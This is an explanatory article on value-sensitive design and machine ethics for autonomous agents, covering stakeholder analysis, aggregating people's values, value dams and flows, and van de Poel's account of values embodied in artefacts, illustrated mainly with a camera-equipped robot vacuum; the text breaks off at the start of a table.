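# Value-Sensitive and Stakeholder-Based Design of Autonomous Agents

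## What design for values and machine ethics each set out to do

Value-sensitive design (VSD) is a method for building technology around the values of the people it affects. Machine ethics is the study of how to make machines behave ethically, sometimes by having them reason about ethics. VSD came out of human-computer interaction, the field that studies how people use software and devices, while machine ethics developed where computer science and moral philosophy overlap. Both apply to autonomous agents, which are robots, vehicles and programs that act without a person directing each move. Some designers now use VSD to make agents behave ethically, by asking the people an agent will affect what matters to them and trying to build the answers into its behavior.

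VSD is one of several approaches that build morally important values into technology systematically and from the start. *Design for values* (Van de Poel, 2024) uses its title phrase for all such approaches, including privacy-by-design and value-based engineering. They all assume that a technology's effects depend on its design as well as its use.

### Where value-sensitive design came from

Batya Friedman, Peter Kahn and the computer scientist Alan Borning gave VSD its standard form at the University of Washington. In *Value Sensitive Design*, Friedman and Hendry (2019) trace it to a 1992 paper by Friedman and Kahn on human agency and responsible computer system design. The name appeared in Friedman's 1996 article for the magazine *Interactions*, and an edited volume came out a year later. CSLI Publications lists a part of that volume on practising value-sensitive design next to one titled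 "Computers as Persons?", so machine agency was a topic early on. In 1999 Friedman and Kahn joined Borning in Seattle, where they set up a laboratory for the method.

The founders of VSD thought that existing work gave engineers too little guidance. As Friedman and Hendry tell it, philosophers had analysed the ethics of computing and social scientists had studied how computers affected organisations, but neither group offered much help to someone about to build a system. Researchers on cooperative work did build systems with values in mind, as did the mostly Scandinavian school of participatory design, which brought workers' knowledge into the design of the systems they would use, but both focused only on the workplace. The founders intended VSD to cover homes and public life too, and any kind of technology. They considered the labels "value-centered" and "value-based" but rejected them because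 these seemed to imply that values would dominate every other consideration in technical work.

In *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, Friedman, Kahn and Borning defined a value as whatever a person or group considers important in life, such as friendship, clean air or morning tea. They also listed thirteen values that often matter in system design, including privacy, trust, autonomy, accountability and calmness, and warned that the list was incomplete. The current definition, in Friedman and Hendry, keeps the original wording and adds a focus on ethics and morality.

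Van de Poel points out that this addition leaves a problem. Some people find it important to treat others differently because of their race or gender, but that does not make discrimination valuable. In his view, designers should aim at what people have reason to value, so they cannot simply accept what stakeholders say is important. Friedman and Hendry are aware of the objection and leave the choice of an ethical framework to each project.

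### The three investigations, on a robot vacuum cleaner

VSD consists of conceptual, empirical and technical investigations. A design team repeats them, using the results of each to correct the others. For example, suppose a company plans a robot vacuum cleaner with a camera. The robot maps the rooms, sends the map to its owner's phone and works out over several weeks when the home is usually empty.

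The team first needs to know whom the device affects. Direct stakeholders are the people or organisations that interact with a system or its output, such as the owner who sets the schedule and reads the map. Indirect stakeholders are all the others its use affects, such as a guest who walks through the camera's view or the neighbour downstairs who hears the motor. Friedman and colleagues introduced the second category because designers tend to forget it. Their example is computerised medical records, which suited the doctors, hospitals and insurers who used them but took too little account of the patients whose privacy was at stake. One person can belong to both groups, and almost anyone could claim to be an indirect stakeholder of something, so it is hard to decide who counts.

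In a conceptual investigation, the team asks which values are at stake and what each one means. If the value is informed consent, the team can start from the five criteria that Friedman and colleagues set out in their analysis of web browsers. A person must receive accurate information about likely harms and benefits (disclosure), interpret it correctly (comprehension), be free from coercion (voluntariness), be capable of consenting (competence), and have a clear chance to accept or decline (agreement). The vacuum's owner might meet all five by reading a settings screen, but the guest never sees the screen and meets none of them. The team can find this out before it builds anything or questions anyone.

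An empirical investigation studies people, using any suitable social science methods. The team might interview owners and visitors, then watch whether those who said they did not mind the camera turn it to the wall anyway. Indirect stakeholders can raise issues that users would not have mentioned. In a project that Friedman and colleagues describe, a camera filmed a public plaza and a large screen showed the live view to people in offices with no window onto the plaza. The researchers surveyed 750 people walking across the plaza and interviewed 30 more. More women than men objected to the camera as an invasion of privacy, whether the images went to a nearby office or to Tokyo.

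In a technical investigation, the team studies the device itself. They may examine existing products, checking whether the current model stores its pictures and whether it sends them to a server. They may also redesign the machine to support the values they have identified, for instance by processing images on board and deleting them, or by replacing the camera with a bump sensor. Every such choice favours some values over others. Removing the camera, for example, protects the guest's privacy but probably makes the robot clean less well.

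The browser project shows why the order is not fixed. The researchers used their five criteria to examine how Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer had handled cookies, the small files by which websites recognise a visitor, between 1995 and 1999. The browsers had improved over that period, but by default they still accepted every cookie without notifying the user. The team then modified the Mozilla browser to show cookies as they arrived. Trials with users revealed a problem that the analysis had missed, which was that people who face constant requests for consent grow numb to them and answer by rote. The team therefore added a sixth criterion, minimal distraction, to its definition of informed consent. A vacuum cleaner that asked every visitor for permission on every pass would have the same problem.

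### Autonomous agents and machine ethics

A web browser mostly waits for its user, but an autonomous agent does not. The usual account of the difference comes from *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (Floridi and Sanders, 2004), which gives three criteria. An agent is interactive if a stimulus can change its state, as when a robot vacuum hits a chair and turns. It is autonomous if it can change its state without a stimulus, as when the vacuum leaves its dock at a time it has set itself. It is adaptive if it can change the rules by which its state changes, as when the vacuum follows a different routine after a month of use. Floridi and Sanders add that whether an agent meets these criteria depends on the level of description. An owner who sees only the vacuum's movements may call it adaptive, while an engineer who reads its learning code sees a fixed program.

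Van de Poel (2023), in *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences*, uses the same three properties and ties autonomy to the absence of human interference. Of the three, adaptivity is the most difficult for a design method to handle, because the properties of an adaptive system depend partly on how it has evolved since its release. What designers settle while building the system (design time) may not hold when it operates (run time).

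Machine ethics directly addresses how a machine behaves at run time. Its researchers want machines that can act ethically on their own, and *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) reports several motives for this. Many researchers fear what increasingly independent machines could do without ethics. Others hope to learn something about an ethical theory by programming it, and a few think that robots might one day behave better than humans. Builders either program in a theory (top-down), let the machine learn from data (bottom-up), or combine the two. Tolmeijer and colleagues searched eight databases and followed up related work. After excluding purely theoretical work, they had 49 papers that described 48 machines.

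The philosopher James Moor distinguishes four senses of "ethical machine" in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*. An ethical impact agent is any machine whose actions have good or bad consequences, such as the robots that replaced child jockeys in Qatar's camel races. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design but does not represent them. A cash machine, for example, hands out the right amount because its makers designed it to. An explicit ethical agent identifies ethical information about a situation and works out what to do from general principles, as the robots in Isaac Asimov's stories do with their three laws. A full ethical agent does the same and also has consciousness, intentionality and free will. The standard example is a normal adult human.

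Moor wanted the field to aim for explicit agents because full ones might never exist and stopping at implicit ones would mean being "content with too little". Tolmeijer and colleagues object that Moor never defines a moral agent and that it is debatable whether an autopilot, a common example of an implicit agent, is an agent at all. Moor's typology has lasted nonetheless, and Czyszczoń (2025) reassesses its usefulness to regulators in light of the European Union's AI Act.

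### A shared question and two first answers

Both fields study how an agent comes to act well. VSD starts by changing the design process, including whom the team consults, which values it writes down, and what it tests. The resulting machine may contain no moral rules or reasoning. A vacuum that lacks a camera because the team considered guests' privacy is an implicit ethical agent in Moor's sense. The process may even end without a product, since Friedman and Hendry count a decision not to build as a legitimate outcome. Machine ethics starts by giving the machine moral rules or moral reasoning. A vacuum designed this way would represent a visitor's claim to privacy, detect that a visitor had come in, and infer that it should switch off its camera. Van de Poel treats the two approaches as rival ways of limiting the unintended consequences of AI, and thinks that neither deals adequately with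 systems that keep changing.

Design for values and machine ethics overlap in practice. In *Agents of Value*, a 2013 lecture to researchers on software agents, Friedman held that agents acting for people must "in some meaningful way understand and account for" what those people consider important. Taken literally, this is a requirement on the machine, but the methods the lecture offered, such as stakeholder analysis and scenario writing, were all exercises for the design team. *A Value-Sensitive Design Approach to Intelligent Agents* (Umbrello and De Bellis, 2018) joins the two more closely. Its example is a self-driving car whose designers agree that safety comes first and plan for the car to follow the rules of the road strictly. Road trials might then favour a car that drives more like a human. Umbrello and De Bellis suggest that to achieve this, designers may have to balance rule-following,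 utility maximisation and risk assessment "in the agent's logic", so the design process would produce a piece of machine ethics.

Designing for stakeholders raises the question of whose morality the machine should follow, which a programmer with a favourite ethical theory can overlook. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, separates the technical problem of how to encode values in an agent from the normative problem of which values to encode, given that people hold very different beliefs about value. A stakeholder-based method treats the normative problem as part of the design work. Friedman, Hendry and Borning (2017), in *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods*, ask designers to justify which groups they include and exclude, and to be open about their own values.

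Designers who consult stakeholders still have to make moral choices themselves. Borning's group faced such choices with UrbanSim, a program that simulates a city's growth over twenty years or more so that planners and residents can compare policies. The people involved wanted incompatible things, including open space, room for business, short commutes and minimal government. According to Friedman and colleagues, the team chose fairness, accountability and democracy as values that the program would support outright, and treated the rest as stakeholder values, which users could weigh for themselves. This division is sensible for a planning tool because people decide after the simulation has run. A robot vacuum cleaner or self-driving car has to act, so somebody must already have decided, if only by default, which values take priority.

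### From a statement of value to a formal specification

For a computer to use what the stakeholders agree on, designers must restate it as a formal specification, which is a statement of required behaviour in logic or mathematics that a machine can compute with or a checking program can verify. A specification for the vacuum cleaner might be that at every time t, if d(t) < 0.5, then b(t) = 0, where d(t) is the distance in metres to the nearest person and b(t) is the speed of the brush. Each symbol stands for something the robot can measure or control, and any record of its movements is enough to determine whether it complied.

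"The robot should be safe around children" contains no measurable quantity or threshold, and it leaves open what should happen when safety conflicts with another goal. Even a sentence that looks like a rule can omit limits that human readers supply without noticing. Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. Moor observes that a robot which applied this law thoroughly might have to roam the world preventing harm, or obstruct its owner's plans because most plans carry some risk.

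Value words are often vague, and a single word can also cover several different demands. Van de Poel distinguishes three conceptions of privacy and shows that a health app would need a different design under each. The same is true of the robot vacuum. If privacy means secrecy, the robot should record as little as possible and delete the data soon. If it means control, people need a way to decide who receives the data, and the system has to store and obey their decisions. If it means contextual integrity, data may flow only where the norms of the setting allow, so a floor plan could go to the repair service but not to an insurer. A programmer could write any of these as a formula, but couldn't use logic to determine which one the guest had in mind.

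Measuring values involves further choices. The UrbanSim team represented values with indicators that the simulation could calculate, such as the acres of rural land converted to urban use each year. Some residents cared about walkable neighbourhoods, so the program had to model walking, which required a finer spatial grid than modelling car traffic alone. With a coarser grid, the program could not have measured walkability, even if the team had listed it as a value.

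Floridi and Sanders offer perhaps the simplest formal account of machine morality. They treat morality as a threshold on an agent's observable quantities: the agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold, and evil if any action violates it. A program could test this for a software agent with numerical outputs, once someone had chosen the quantities and set the threshold. For the vacuum cleaner, that means deciding whether half a metre is far enough from a crawling child.

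## Who counts as a stakeholder and what their answers establish

Parents may disagree about whether half a metre is far enough for a robot to stay from a crawling child. A design team that wants to settle this by consulting people has to decide whom to ask and what their answers justify.

### An indirect stakeholder can be almost anyone

The definition of an indirect stakeholder sets no minimum on how much a system must affect a person. A robot vacuum affects the guest it films, the neighbour who hears it, the cleaner who loses an hour's work a week, and the people who live beside the factory that makes its battery. Ajmani, Houtti and colleagues (2026), in *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work*, repeat VSD researchers' earlier point that, in theory, every human could qualify.

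In their survey of methods, Friedman and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that the team list as many indirect stakeholder groups as it can, then give priority to those the system affects strongly, particularly if there is a moral issue, and to large groups it affects somewhat. Listing widely at the start can help a team recognize important groups, as when one team working on a phone app for bus passengers came to see the drivers as key indirect stakeholders. But the team has to judge which effects are strong and which issues are moral, usually before it has spoken to the people concerned.

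Deciding who counts as a stakeholder matters because people in different positions give different answers. In the plaza study, Friedman and colleagues asked some of the same questions of office workers who watched the plaza on a screen and of the people the camera filmed. Men who were filmed were more likely than men who watched to be concerned about where the images might appear, while women's answers did not differ between the two positions. If the researchers had questioned only the office workers, they would have underestimated how many of the filmed men were concerned. In another project, on phone software for monitoring teenagers, participants first took the role of a parent who used the software, then that of a parent whose child had a friend monitored this way.

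Researchers also have power over the people they consult. In *Eight grand challenges for value sensitive design from the 2016 Lorentz workshop*, Friedman, Harbers and colleagues (2021) concede that VSD projects had not directly addressed power, and that in social research generally the researchers decide who is heard, in what order and how. An assembly-line worker may have no control over a new system and good reason to fear criticising it in front of a manager, so inviting the worker to a meeting achieves little unless it is safe to speak there.

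### Testing the definition on hard cases

Ajmani and colleagues examine what the stakeholder concept implies by applying it to hypothetical people. They imagine a system that judges use in sentencing to predict how likely a convicted defendant is to reoffend. They take two premises from the VSD literature. The first is that a person is a stakeholder if and only if they use the system or its output, or the system affects them. The second is that designers should value a person's perspective if and only if that person is a stakeholder.

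A judge who uses a tool that predicts reoffending counts as a stakeholder because judges interact with the tool, so designers should value the judge's perspective, as expected. The owner of a for-profit prison also counts, because the tool affects the owner. If it overestimates the risk of reoffending, courts may send more people to prison and the owner will earn more. By the same reasoning, designers should value the owner's perspective too. Ajmani and colleagues expect most people to object to this conclusion, but the definition of a stakeholder doesn't exclude people whose interest is purely financial.

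The definition can also exclude people who seem to be stakeholders, such as a legislator who votes on whether courts may use T but will never operate it. One could reply that T affects legislators through their voters, who could turn them out of office, but that would not apply to a legislator elected for life. One could also reply that any legislator might one day stand trial, but so might everyone else, and a corrupt legislator would then have a stronger claim to be heard than an honest one. To rule out such replies, Ajmani and colleagues imagine a "divine alien legislator", legitimately elected by the people of Earth, who lives light years away and does not care what happens here. Nothing on Earth can affect this being, so it is not a stakeholder, even though it has the authority to decide whether anyone may use T.

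Defenders of VSD could object to the second premise. Friedman and colleagues ask designers to justify including or excluding each group, not to give weight to everyone a system affects. Designers can also consult the prison owner, for example about how many cells are free, without doing what the owner wants. Still, the hard cases show that the definition itself doesn't provide reasons for including or excluding a group.

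Ajmani and colleagues borrow one fix from research on business organisations, where the stakeholder concept began. They define a legitimate stakeholder as someone to whom the system has a moral or contractual obligation. They use this test to exclude the prison owner, who has no contract and no moral claim beyond the basic ones that everyone has, and to admit the alien, because voters chose it to make policy. Admitting the alien requires the further premise that a system has obligations to whoever holds legitimate authority over it. A guest's claim to privacy from a robot vacuum may also be one of the basic claims that everyone has, in which case it is unclear why the guest would be a legitimate stakeholder when the prison owner is not.

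Their other proposal keeps VSD's definition and adds a ranking from critical race theory, a body of work on how laws and institutions sustain racial inequality. Designers would give priority to stakeholders from systematically marginalised groups, so a previously convicted person from a racial minority would come before the prison owner. This resolves the conflict and makes the moral commitment visible to critics. It also requires designers to adopt a moral theory to decide whose answers should take priority before consulting any stakeholders.

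### Standing, measurement and aggregation

Even the members of a well-chosen group disagree with each other. In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, Seth Baum (2020) argues that a machine meant to follow society's combined ethical views has no single combined view to find, because the result depends on three decisions. These are standing (whose views to include), measurement (how to find out what those views are), and aggregation (how to combine them into one view that can guide the machine).

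Baum's running example is a self-driving car that learns how fast to drive from its occupants. Driving faster saves them time but uses more energy, which harms people outside the car. Baum cites a study in which the energy efficiency of self-driving cars varied by 13% depending on how they were programmed to drive. If the car learns only from its occupants, nobody else has standing. Designers who want to include more people must decide whether to count children and future generations. Elections leave out children, although about a quarter of humanity is under fifteen, and future generations will live with the pollution. The same question applies to animals, because a farm robot that learned its values only from humans might treat livestock no better than factory farms do now.

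People's views are hard to measure because people are inconsistent. Suppose the car's owner is an environmentalist who likes to drive fast. The car will drive fast if it learns from her driving, but save energy if it learns from a questionnaire about how she ought to drive. Both methods are easy to build, and a designer could argue that either captures her true view. Baum also cites a review of 41 studies that measured how steeply people discount future gains and losses. The rates ranged from −6%, at which the future matters more than the present, to infinity, at which it does not matter at all. Much of this variation seemed to come from differences in how researchers measured the rates.

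Some theorists would instead have the machine work out what people would want after ideal reflection. Baum doubts that this reliably improves matters. For example, the philosopher David Benatar reflected carefully and concluded that it is wrong to have children, which would end humanity if everyone acted on it. Infants, animals and people not yet born cannot fill in a questionnaire, so the designers have to choose someone to answer for them.

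Combining people's preferences can fail even when each person's view is clear. Suppose three flatmates are choosing when the robot vacuum should run. From most to least preferred, Ana ranks the times morning, afternoon, evening; Ben ranks them afternoon, evening, morning; and Chloe ranks them evening, morning, afternoon. Ana and Chloe prefer morning to afternoon, Ana and Ben prefer afternoon to evening, and Ben and Chloe prefer evening to morning. Each time loses to another by two votes to one, so majority voting produces no winner. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785.

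Weighting preferences by strength might break the circle, but the team would then have to compare how strongly different people feel. Some people also hold values they refuse to trade for anything else. Baum points out that if one person wants an absolute ban on heavy pollution and another wants an absolute right to drive as they please, their preferences are infinitely strong and opposed.

A team that never thinks about how to combine people's input will still end up with a rule for doing so. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from the people who wrote to it, so a minority who wrote repeatedly had the most influence and taught it to be obscene. One vote per person might have prevented that, though it can let a majority override a minority's interests.

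*Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, by Kevin Baum and Slavkovik, distinguishes this social aggregation, which combines different people's views, from moral aggregation, which combines considerations such as different values into one judgement. A team designing a robot vacuum needs to do both, because it must weigh the guest's view against the owner's and privacy against clean floors. Researchers have proposed formal methods for computing an agreement among stakeholders, but someone must still choose whose views to include.

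Designers also cannot leave the three decisions to the machine. Seth Baum observes that a vote on who may vote already needs an electorate, and gives the example of women in the United States and elsewhere, who first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them.

### Value dams and flows

VSD has its own aggregation method, called value dams and flows, which Miller, Friedman, Jancke and Gill developed in 2007 while working on a system for sharing knowledge and code inside a large software company. According to the survey by Friedman and colleagues, the team first discards every option that draws strong objections, called dams, from even a small percentage of stakeholders. Among the remaining options, the team favours those that a good percentage of people find appealing, called flows. Projects have generally set the threshold for a dam at around 7 to 10%, though Friedman and colleagues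 call the right figure an open research question.

Later projects used the method in more sensitive settings. One group showed patients with heart implants rough models of ways to secure the devices against tampering, including a password on a bracelet or tattooed on the skin, and ruled out the approaches that patients found objectionable. In the project on monitoring teenagers, researchers used dams to identify data that the software should not collect or share with parents.

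To illustrate the method with invented numbers, suppose a team asks 200 people about three designs for a robot vacuum. Of these people, 160 own a robot vacuum and 40 often visit homes that have one.

| Design (invented figures) | Find it appealing | Strongly object |
|---|---|---|
| Camera sends live video to the owner's phone | 140 (70%) | 24 (12%) |
| Camera images stay on the robot, which deletes them after each run | 110 (55%) | 8 (4%) |
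| No camera, only a bump sensor | 50 (25%) | 4 (2%) |

With a 10% threshold, the team discards live video, the most popular design, because 12% strongly object. It then favours the camera that deletes its images, a design that more than half the group like. The bump sensor remains available, but few people want it.

The outcome depends on how many people from each group the team asks, so choosing the sample is also a decision about standing. Suppose that 8 of the 24 people who object to live video are owners (5% of the owners) and 16 are visitors (40% of the visitors). If the team had asked 180 owners and 20 visitors, and each group had objected at the same rate, 9 owners and 8 visitors would have objected, or 8.5% of the sample. Live video would then pass a 10% threshold but not a 7% one.

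Dams protect minorities whom a simple majority would outvote, but they also let a minority block a feature for a bad reason. If 12% of residents in a block of flats strongly objected to a lobby robot that greeted people in Turkish, a team that followed the method would drop the greeting, just as it dropped the video.

### What people value and what is valuable

The visitors seem to have a moral claim and the residents seem to have a prejudice, but a count of strong objections cannot tell the two apart. Van de Poel's distinction between what people value and what they have reason to value is meant for such cases. Noëmi Manders-Huits had already made the distinction into a general charge against VSD in 2011. Jacobs and Huldtgren (2018), in *Why value sensitive design needs ethical commitments*, quote her complaint that it lacks a "methodological account for distinguishing genuine moral values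 from mere preferences, wishes, and whims". The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Interviews and surveys show what stakeholders value.
2. People can value things that are not valuable, so the fact that they value something does not show that it is valuable.
3. To justify serving one value at the expense of another, designers need to know what is valuable.
4. VSD contains no ethical theory that would take designers from what people value to what is valuable.
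5. VSD therefore cannot, by itself, justify such a choice.

VSD's founders accept the second premise. In their early account of the method, Friedman and colleagues warned against inferring "ought" from "is", a mistake they called the naturalistic fallacy. They later argued that some values are universal, which could seem to avoid the problem. According to *Toward a Clearer Process for Value Sensitive Artificial Intelligence*, the founders moved from vague sympathy for universal values to certainty that some exist, and then to giving no definitive answer. Jacobs and Huldtgren think it doesn't matter whether universal values exist, since a value held by every human would still only be a fact about what people value.

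The third premise should not apply to every design choice, since a designer can offer a blue vacuum cleaner without showing that blue is morally better than grey. *Value-sensitive design and global digital health* identifies morning tea, one of the founders' own examples, as a value that is not moral. It proposes that designers first investigate which values are moral, then treat the others only as factors in a trade-off, alongside cost and user satisfaction. The premise is strongest where one person's convenience conflicts with another's moral claim, as when a robot films a guest.

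Friedman and colleagues have most reason to dispute the fourth premise, because conceptual investigations do draw on moral philosophy. The team that studied browser cookies took its criteria for informed consent partly from the Belmont Report, a statement of principles for protecting research participants. Critics reply that VSD uses philosophy too loosely to support this objection. Jacobs and Huldtgren cite Anders Albrechtslund's complaint that it is unclear which theories and values the method includes. A good analysis of consent also gives designers little help in deciding how much safety or comfort to give up for it. In 2026, *A Novel Pathway for Integrating Ethics into Digital Technology Design* still described VSD as "not well-equipped" to separate defensible values from users' preferences.

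Stakeholders may also fail to notice values that matter, as Van de Poel notes in lecture slides published by KNVI, a Dutch association of information professionals. Owners and visitors might discuss the camera at length without mentioning that nobody can replace the battery, so the whole machine becomes waste when the battery fails.

Stakeholders' answers can serve as evidence in a moral argument. Suppose a survey shows that many visitors strongly object to a home robot sending live video of them. If it is also wrong to film visitors in a private home against their will, then the robot should not send video of those visitors. The survey establishes what the visitors want, which the designers might have guessed wrongly, but the principle about filming needs a separate justification.

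### Adding an ethical theory

Jacobs and Huldtgren want designers to get such principles from an explicit ethical theory. They reject the most general theories because an instruction to maximise utility or follow Kant's categorical imperative is too abstract to settle a particular design. They also reject purely case-based reasoning, in which designers compare a new case with one that people have already judged. Designers need a principle to say that two cases are alike in the ways that matter, so this approach implicitly relies on principles.

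Jacobs and Huldtgren prefer a mid-level theory, which is a small set of principles suited to one field. The best-known example is Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's theory of medical ethics, whose principles are respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and justice. Each principle creates an obligation that holds unless it conflicts with an equal or stronger one. People who disagree about the foundations of ethics can often accept the same mid-level principles. A utilitarian may respect the autonomy of research subjects because of the consequences and a Kantian because of duty, but they can work on the same design team. Jacobs and Huldtgren also require that the theory be simple enough for non-ethicists to use.

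*Capability Sensitive Design for Health and Wellbeing Technologies* combines value-sensitive design (VSD) with the capability approach, which evaluates arrangements by what people are actually able to do and be. A designer using this approach can ask whether a feature expands a person's real opportunities, even if that person has grown used to having few and does not complain.

Designers who adopt an ethical theory have to defend it. Friedman and Hendry declined to adopt one because, in their view, moral discourse is full of disagreement, and Van de Poel gives a similar reason in his slides for doubting that a theory would end disputes among stakeholders. Jacobs and Huldtgren concede that people rank and balance mid-level principles differently, and that it's unclear how to justify a decision when two principles conflict. They also leave designers free to choose their theory. Choosing one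 makes the designers' commitments visible, but a stakeholder who disagrees with the theory may feel overruled by a choice that designers made before the consultation began.

The choice of ethical theory can affect which values a team notices. In *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy*, 71 trainee IT professionals applied utilitarianism, virtue ethics and deontology (the ethics of duty) to three products, one real and two fictitious. Each theory brought out different issues, so the researchers recommended using several. Even with all three, the trainees concentrated on individual and currently fashionable values and neglected social and environmental ones. The experiment is good evidence that theories help people think of values, but it did not test whether a team can use a theory to decide which value should prevail.

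### Relying on a fair procedure

Designers can also answer the objection by arguing that people deserve a say in decisions that affect them, and that a fair process makes the result legitimate even though people still disagree about it. In doing so, they give up the claim that their consultation discovers what is valuable. Gabriel takes a related approach to AI, looking for principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse as fair, and public consultations on how language models should behave draw on a similar ideal. Baum quotes a blunt version from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote that the people programming an AI have no automatic right "to cast a vote larger than anyone else".

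This reply avoids inferring that something is valuable from the fact that people value it. But it depends on the moral premise that the people affected deserve a say, and perhaps an equal one, which no survey can establish. The reply's main attraction is that this premise is modest, many people share it, and a designer can accept it without taking sides between Kant and the utilitarians.

The main drawback of a principle of equal say is that it does not determine whether a visitor who comes once a year should count as much as the owner, whether to trust what people say or what they do, or how many objections should block a design. Baum concludes that the appeal to procedure gives "weak support and limited guidance". In his view, it can reduce how far designers impose their own ethics on others but cannot stop them from doing so.

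A fair process may also produce a bad result, such as the decision to drop the Turkish greeting. If the team accepts that result, it builds the residents' prejudice into the robot, and if it refuses, it relies on a moral standard that did not come from the process. Some people instead defend consultation by arguing that crowds tend to make better decisions than individuals. Baum replies that this argument is circular unless the standard for "better" comes from outside the crowd.

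People may also try to rig the process once they know that a machine will follow it. Baum (2024) argues in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* that they could manipulate society's combined values to bias the systems built on them. The dams in the vacuum example would be easy to manipulate. In a survey of 200 people with a 10% threshold, a rival manufacturer would need only about twenty recruits to block a popular design.

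A team can combine the two replies, much as the UrbanSim group fixed a few values in advance and left the rest to users. The vacuum team might decide on moral grounds to rule out live video of unwilling visitors and to protect the Turkish greeting, and use dams and flows only for the remaining choices. It would then have to defend those fixed rules to the owners and residents who reject them, and explain its choice of participants to the people it never asked.

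## When an artificial agent embodies a value

Suppose the vacuum team settles its disagreements and builds a robot that deletes its pictures after every run to protect guests' privacy. An inspector wants to know whether the robot respects privacy. The team's notes record only what the team hoped to achieve. Waiting to see whether pictures leak could take years, and a leak might be the fault of an owner who had tampered with the software.

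In 2020 van de Poel proposed a way to judge the robot itself, extending an account of ordinary artefacts that he and Peter Kroes had published in 2014. He wanted a test that people could apply before a system went into use and that did not treat machines as moral agents like humans.

### Intended, embodied and realised values

An intended value is one the designers aim at, and a realised value is one the system serves once people use it. An embodied value is one that the designers intended and that proper use of the system realises. If the vacuum's deletion routine has a bug, the robot does not embody privacy, even though the team intended it to. If the routine works but an owner switches it off, the robot still embodies privacy but does not protect the privacy of the owner's guests.

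Van de Poel argues for judging systems by the values they embody. His argument builds on his view that a thing is valuable when people have reason to value it, and that those reasons must come from the thing itself. Someone who has promised you a watch has a reason to guard it from thieves, but that reason comes from the promise and would be the same if the watch were ugly. Philosophers call the mistake of counting such reasons toward a thing's value the wrong-kind-of-reasons problem.

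An inspector who judges whether an agent embodies a value by its designers' intentions or by its results can be misled. Good intentions reflect well on the designers, even if the agent they built does not embody the value. Results may reflect misuse or bad luck, so a single fatal crash does not show that a self-driving car is unsafe.

The distinction also helps a team decide what to fix. If the robot embodies privacy but owners misuse it, the team can try to change how they use it. If the robot does not embody the value the team intended, the team has to change the design. If the system causes harm that nobody considered, such as discriminating against some users, the team may need to add a value like fair treatment to its aims and design for it.

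### The conditions for embodiment

On van de Poel and Kroes's definition, an artefact *x* embodies a value *V* if:

1. designers made *x* for *V*;
2. using *x* is conducive to *V* in appropriate circumstances; and
3. using *x* is conducive to *V* because designers made it for *V*.

A sea dike embodies the value of safety because engineers design it to protect people from floods, and it does so because of that design. A bread knife can kill, but it does not embody that disvalue because nobody designed it for killing. A badly made pacemaker does not embody the value of patient well-being because it does not contribute to it, even though its makers designed it to.

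The requirement that the value follow from the design rules out accidental successes. Suppose the makers of a robot vacuum add a recording light to protect guests' privacy, but no guest ever notices it. The guests' privacy is protected anyway, because the camera's cheap lens happens to blur every face. The makers designed for privacy and the robot serves it, but only because of the lens, so a better lens in next year's model would end the protection.

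Whether an artificial agent embodies a value depends largely on what counts as its proper use. Van de Poel treats an artefact as a physical object together with a use plan, which describes how to use the object to achieve a goal. Two companies could therefore sell identical robots that embody different values, if one sells them for cleaning and the other for surveillance.

### Harm that nobody intended

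Van de Poel raises a harder case, in which a recommender system designed to serve its customers steadily draws them into circles where they hear only opinions like their own. It spreads falsehood, although nobody meant it to. By the definition above, the recommender does not embody untruth, and he admits that this conclusion might seem mistaken.

One solution, proposed by the philosopher Michael Klenk in 2021, is to drop the condition about intentions. Klenk argues that intentions are often impossible to discover. A designer may choose wood because it is cheap, local or pleasant to touch, and no one can tell which from the finished object. A manufacturer could also copy a product exactly but with different intentions, and the two physically identical objects would then embody different values. Klenk adds that a value fixed by the designer's intentions cannot change when people find new uses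 for an object, such as playing religious sermons on portable cassette players.

Klenk relies instead on affordances, the actions that an object makes possible for certain people in certain conditions. An artefact embodies a value if there is reason to welcome an ability it gives people, and a disvalue if there is reason to oppose that ability. An AK-47 lets people kill easily, so it embodies a disvalue whatever its designer intended, even if nobody ever fires it.

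Van de Poel objects that if intentions were not required, artefacts would embody too many values, and a bread knife would embody killing. In response, Klenk grades affordances by how many people would gain the ability, how likely they would be to succeed if they tried, and how normal the circumstances are. This rules out the spoon, since killing someone with one might take years. It is less clear that it rules out the bread knife, since most adults could kill someone with one in an ordinary kitchen. Klenk also concedes that there is little hope of defining "normal" without value judgements.

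Affordances may not explain the recommender either. Klenk ties them to what people could do if they aimed to do it, but the recommender's customers do not aim to be misinformed. Klenk could reply that the system enables liars to reach a large audience. That would account for part of the harm, but not for the harm to a customer who comes to believe something false that no liar was trying to spread.

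Van de Poel keeps the condition about intentions but notes that design continues after release. Users also take part in design when they invent a new use and teach it to others. If people notice a good side effect and start designing for it, the artefact comes to embody the corresponding value. If a bad side effect keeps occurring, the designers become obliged to redesign the system. He would say that, until they do, the recommender fails to embody positive values such as truthfulness, not that it embodies untruth.

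This reply is good enough for an inspector with a list of required values, since a recommender that does not embody truthfulness fails the inspection. But it describes the recommender poorly, because a bread knife does not embody truthfulness either, yet it does not mislead anyone. The designers' obligation to redesign the system does not capture what is wrong with it in the meantime. Suppose the company learns about the falsehoods and leaves the system alone because it is profitable. The company is then to blame, but on this account the recommender still does not embody a disvalue, because the company is aiming at profit and merely tolerates the falsehoods.

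Redesign also has a practical limit. Van de Poel later listed three causes of unintended consequences: designers may take too little care, they may lack knowledge that more care would not have given them, or the outcome may depend on events and choices that have not happened yet. More care helps with the first. With the other two, the obligation to redesign begins only after the harm is apparent, and an adaptive system may have changed again before the engineers finish.

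### The five parts of an AI system

A recommender works only together with the people who run it and the rules they follow, so Van de Poel applies his account to sociotechnical systems, which depend on people and social rules as well as hardware. Traditional ones, such as a railway, consist of technical artefacts, human agents and institutions, his term for social rules ranging from laws to habits of politeness. AI systems also contain artificial agents and what he calls technical norms, rules in computer code that regulate those agents' behaviour. The table applies the account to an imaginary self-driving taxi service.

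| Part | Example | Can it embody a value? |
|---|---|---|
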